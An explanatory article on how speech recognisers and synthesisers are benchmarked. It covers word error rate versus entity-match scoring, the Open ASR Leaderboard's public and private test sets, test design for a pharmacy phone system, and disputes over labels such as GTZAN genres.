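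Public benchmarks differ in what their reference transcripts include. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard*, the references for AMI, a collection of meetings, keep hesitations and self-corrections, while those for SPGISpeech, a collection of financial meetings, do not. Before scoring, the leaderboard's software removes punctuation, capitalisation and filler words such as "um", and standardises spelling and numbers. This makes recognisers with different transcription styles easier to compare. It also treats "um" as irrelevant, which suits most people reading minutes but not a clinician who studies hesitation.

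Some words have two correct spellings. Josh Talks (2026), an Indian media company that tests speech recognisers, gives the example of "doctor", which people write in either Devanagari or Latin script in Hindi sentences. If the reference contains only one spelling, the other counts as an error. Josh Talks' *Benchmark Report* describes having people add acceptable spelling variants to the references by hand to avoid this.

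### How the metric defines the task

Even with a perfect reference, the WER weights every word equally. Suppose a caller says "Please send the invoice today. The total is ninety dollars." One recogniser writes "that invoice" instead of "the invoice", and another writes "nineteen dollars" instead of "ninety dollars". Each has made one error in ten words, so both have a WER of 10%. A clerk could act on the first transcript without noticing the mistake, but acting on the second would produce an invoice 71 dollars short.

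An entity-based metric scores only the details that someone will act on:

$$\text{entity match} = \frac{\text{critical values the transcript preserves}}{\text{critical values in the recording}}$$

If the critical values here are the deadline and the amount, the first recogniser scores 100% and the second 50%.

*Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports a real case of this difference. The benchmark, made by Besimple AI, has 300 recordings of people speaking at work, with 1,482 critical values such as file paths, phone numbers and commands. Whisper large-v3 and a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet both had a WER near 10%. Whisper preserved 87.31% of the critical values and Parakeet 78.81%, so Whisper got about 188 wrong and Parakeet about 314.

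Each recording contains about five critical values. If errors were independent, Whisper would get every value right in about 51% of recordings and Parakeet in 31%. Errors probably cluster in difficult recordings, so the true percentages are likely to be higher. Still, a modest difference in accuracy per value can matter a good deal to someone who needs a whole command to be correct.

A developer choosing by the leaderboard's main ranking would have picked Parakeet instead. In March 2026, its average WER on the public English test sets was 6.32%, compared with 7.44% for Whisper.

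Entity match misses errors outside the entities it scores. A recogniser that turns "do not delete the file" into "do now delete the file" preserves the file's name but reverses the instruction, so a developer needs the WER too. The scoring also relies on a language model to decide whether a reader could recover each value from the transcript. This lets a recogniser write "dash dash dry run" for a typed command without penalty, but the language model's mistakes then affect the score. Besimple uses an open model in a fixed version, so others can check its decisions. Hume AI's leaderboard is stricter and counts a name, number or code only if the recogniser transcribes it exactly.

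In speech synthesis, too, a single score can hide differences between systems. Ayllon and colleagues had people rate 31 synthesiser configurations on seven qualities, and none ranked in the top five on all seven. Gemini 3.1 Flash led on expressiveness, while Kokoro-82M, a small open model, led on keeping a voice stable over long passages. An audiobook developer might care about both qualities, but an average over all seven would not show how well either system performs on those two.

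### A procedure for a development team

Suppose a pharmacy wants a recogniser for repeat prescriptions that customers leave by phone. The team can begin by listing changes to a call and the effect that each should have on the transcript:

| Change to the call | Correct effect |
|---|---|
| "Fifteen milligrams" becomes "fifty milligrams" | The dose changes |
| "I need the inhaler" becomes "I don't need the inhaler" | The request is reversed |
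| A different customer reads the same words | None |
| The customer calls from a car instead of a kitchen | None |
| The customer says "um" before the name of the drug | None |
| The customer says "two boxes, no, three" | Depends on whether the pharmacy wants a record or an order |

Two engineers could work on the same recogniser for months while assuming different answers for the last row, so it helps to write the list down.

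Each row then becomes a test. Where possible, the team should record both versions instead of editing one. For changes that shouldn't matter, the team measures how often the order stays correct. For changes that should matter, it measures how often the recogniser gets both versions right:

$$S_\text{irrelevant} = P(\text{both correct} \mid \text{same order}), \qquad S_\text{relevant} = P(\text{both correct} \mid \text{different orders})$$

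Counting correct pairs is safer than counting unchanged answers. A program that wrote "fifteen milligrams" for every call would look perfectly robust to accents and car noise, but it would score zero on the pairs with different doses.

If the team tests 300 independent pairs and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a recogniser with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). A 1% failure rate may be too high for drug doses.

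Next, the team must divide its ordinary recordings into training and test sets. If every customer made five calls and a random fifth of all calls went into the test set, the chance that a test caller's other four calls were all in the test set too would be $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, so nearly every test call would come from someone whose voice was also in the training set. The team should therefore put all of a customer's calls in the same set. It should do the same with pharmacy branches and dates, since phone systems and products change.

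Holding out customers, branches and months all at once wastes a lot of data. If the team held out a fifth of each, and the three were unrelated, only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of calls would be new in every respect, and 51% would remain for training. Testing each separately wastes less. It also helps to locate a problem, because a recogniser that does badly only at new branches probably depends on something about the familiar ones. In a medical study, the team would also match the groups on confounders such as age.

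Someone has to listen to the test recordings and correct the references before the team trusts any of these scores, since Lebryk and colleagues showed that recognisers can score higher by reproducing a benchmark's mistakes. The team should also keep one test set private and use it rarely. Suppose it compares 20 versions of the recogniser on 1,000 calls, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 1.8 points above the true accuracy on average. The team could mistake that for progress, so it should choose a version on one set and measure its accuracy on another.

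### Private and newly collected test sets

The private part of the Open ASR Leaderboard contains about 30 hours of English speech in 11 sets, from the data companies Appen and DataoceanAI. It includes scripted and conversational speech in American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. Hugging Face runs the recognisers itself and publishes average scores, such as those for scripted speech or non-American accents. It withholds the scores for individual sets so that developers can't tune their models to one accent or supplier.

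A recogniser could have a higher WER on the private sets without having learned the public benchmarks' quirks, because conversation is harder to transcribe than read speech and an unfamiliar accent causes domain shift. Changes in rank, which the leaderboard lists in their own column, are more informative because all the recognisers are tested on the same recordings. But a recogniser can also drop in rank because it is weak on Indian English. The fairest test for learned quirks would use new recordings that resemble the public ones as closely as possible, like the 2026 parliamentary speeches used for VoxPopuli.

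Newly collected speech has been better at exposing gaps in what public benchmarks cover. In June 2025, DrivenData compared the 6% to 7% WER of leading recognisers on adult speech with the 40% to 76% WER of Whisper and a child-tuned version of it on three collections of preschool children's speech. Josh Talks collected 536 hours of speech from 36,691 speakers across India, and reports that recognisers with single-digit WERs on academic test sets perform poorly on speech from real callers. Leaderboard scores alone would have badly misled a developer in both cases. The models need not have learned a shortcut, though, since preschool children and callers in rural districts may simply sound unlike the training data.

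The leaderboard has been adding such speech. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents in November. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes new Hindi and Indian English sets with 4,888 speakers, none of whom appears in both the public and private parts.

A recogniser that does better on short recordings may not do better on long ones. On the leaderboard's public sets of short English clips, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had an average WER of 5.63% and Whisper large-v3 had 7.44%. On long recordings, both had 11.2%. A team that wants to transcribe hour-long meetings should choose using the results for long recordings.

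### Disputes about relevance

People do not always agree on what a task requires. To look for wrong labels in GTZAN, Sturm first had to decide what a label such as "blues" meant. He collected the tags that users of the music site Last.fm had given to the songs and artists, and defined each genre by the most common tags among its excerpts rather than by a definition from musicology. He counted an excerpt as mislabelled if its tags had too little in common with those of its genre, or too much in common with those of another.

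This makes the definition of each category explicit, but it also bases that definition partly on the dataset's own excerpts. Two zydeco musicians, Clifton Chenier and Buckwheat Zydeco, account for 24 of the 100 blues excerpts. Zydeco is accordion-led dance music from Louisiana, and many blues fans would object to its inclusion. Because Sturm derived the meaning of "blues" partly from these excerpts, they do not count as errors under his method.

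Emotion is at least as hard to define. Ayllon and colleagues compared people's ratings of synthetic speech with those of audio language models. The average correlation for expressiveness was 0.47, but it fell to 0.25 when they left out tests in which the text or instructions made the intended emotion plain. Agreement was also lower on clips that people rated inconsistently. If listeners can't agree on whether a voice sounds resentful, a model that differs from the majority isn't clearly wrong.

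Researchers can replace a vague task with a narrower one. Sturm and Flexer cite a proposal that music researchers work on simplified, exactly defined problems. A call centre could likewise ask whether a customer will request a manager within the next minute, which anyone can check afterwards, rather than whether the customer is angry. But the narrow task may leave out what people cared about, since some angry customers just hang up. Where no substitute is good enough, researchers can at least report how often people agree with one another, so readers know how well a perfect system could score.

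A list of irrelevant properties will also never be complete. Few people would have thought to list inaudible sound in a test of genre recognition. If a system passes every test on the list, the team has evidence about those properties only, and needs other methods to find the rest. Partial-input tests can reveal unexpected information, and recordings from a new place can break correlations that nobody has noticed. The team can add any new failure it finds to the list and test the next version for it.

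Public benchmarks are still useful because they let buyers compare systems on the same tests, which would be impossible if each developer chose its own. By March 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard covered 86 systems on 12 datasets, with code that anyone can run, and outside contributors had added 56 models. Comparing results across many datasets helps to catch a recogniser that does suspiciously well on one.

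Private sets lack some of these advantages. Outsiders found the repetitions in GTZAN and the missing words in VoxPopuli because they could listen to the recordings and read the labels. If a private set had the same faults, only its owners could find them. The owners may also have interests of their own. A commenter on Hugging Face's announcement pointed out that Appen and DataoceanAI also sell training data to developers of recognisers. Hugging Face had asked both companies not to supply the test recordings to clients, but acknowledged that similar data from the same supplier could still help. Hugging Face therefore uses two suppliers and leaves the private sets out of the default ranking. An operator could also let an independent auditor check the references, or publish each private set once a new one has replaced it.
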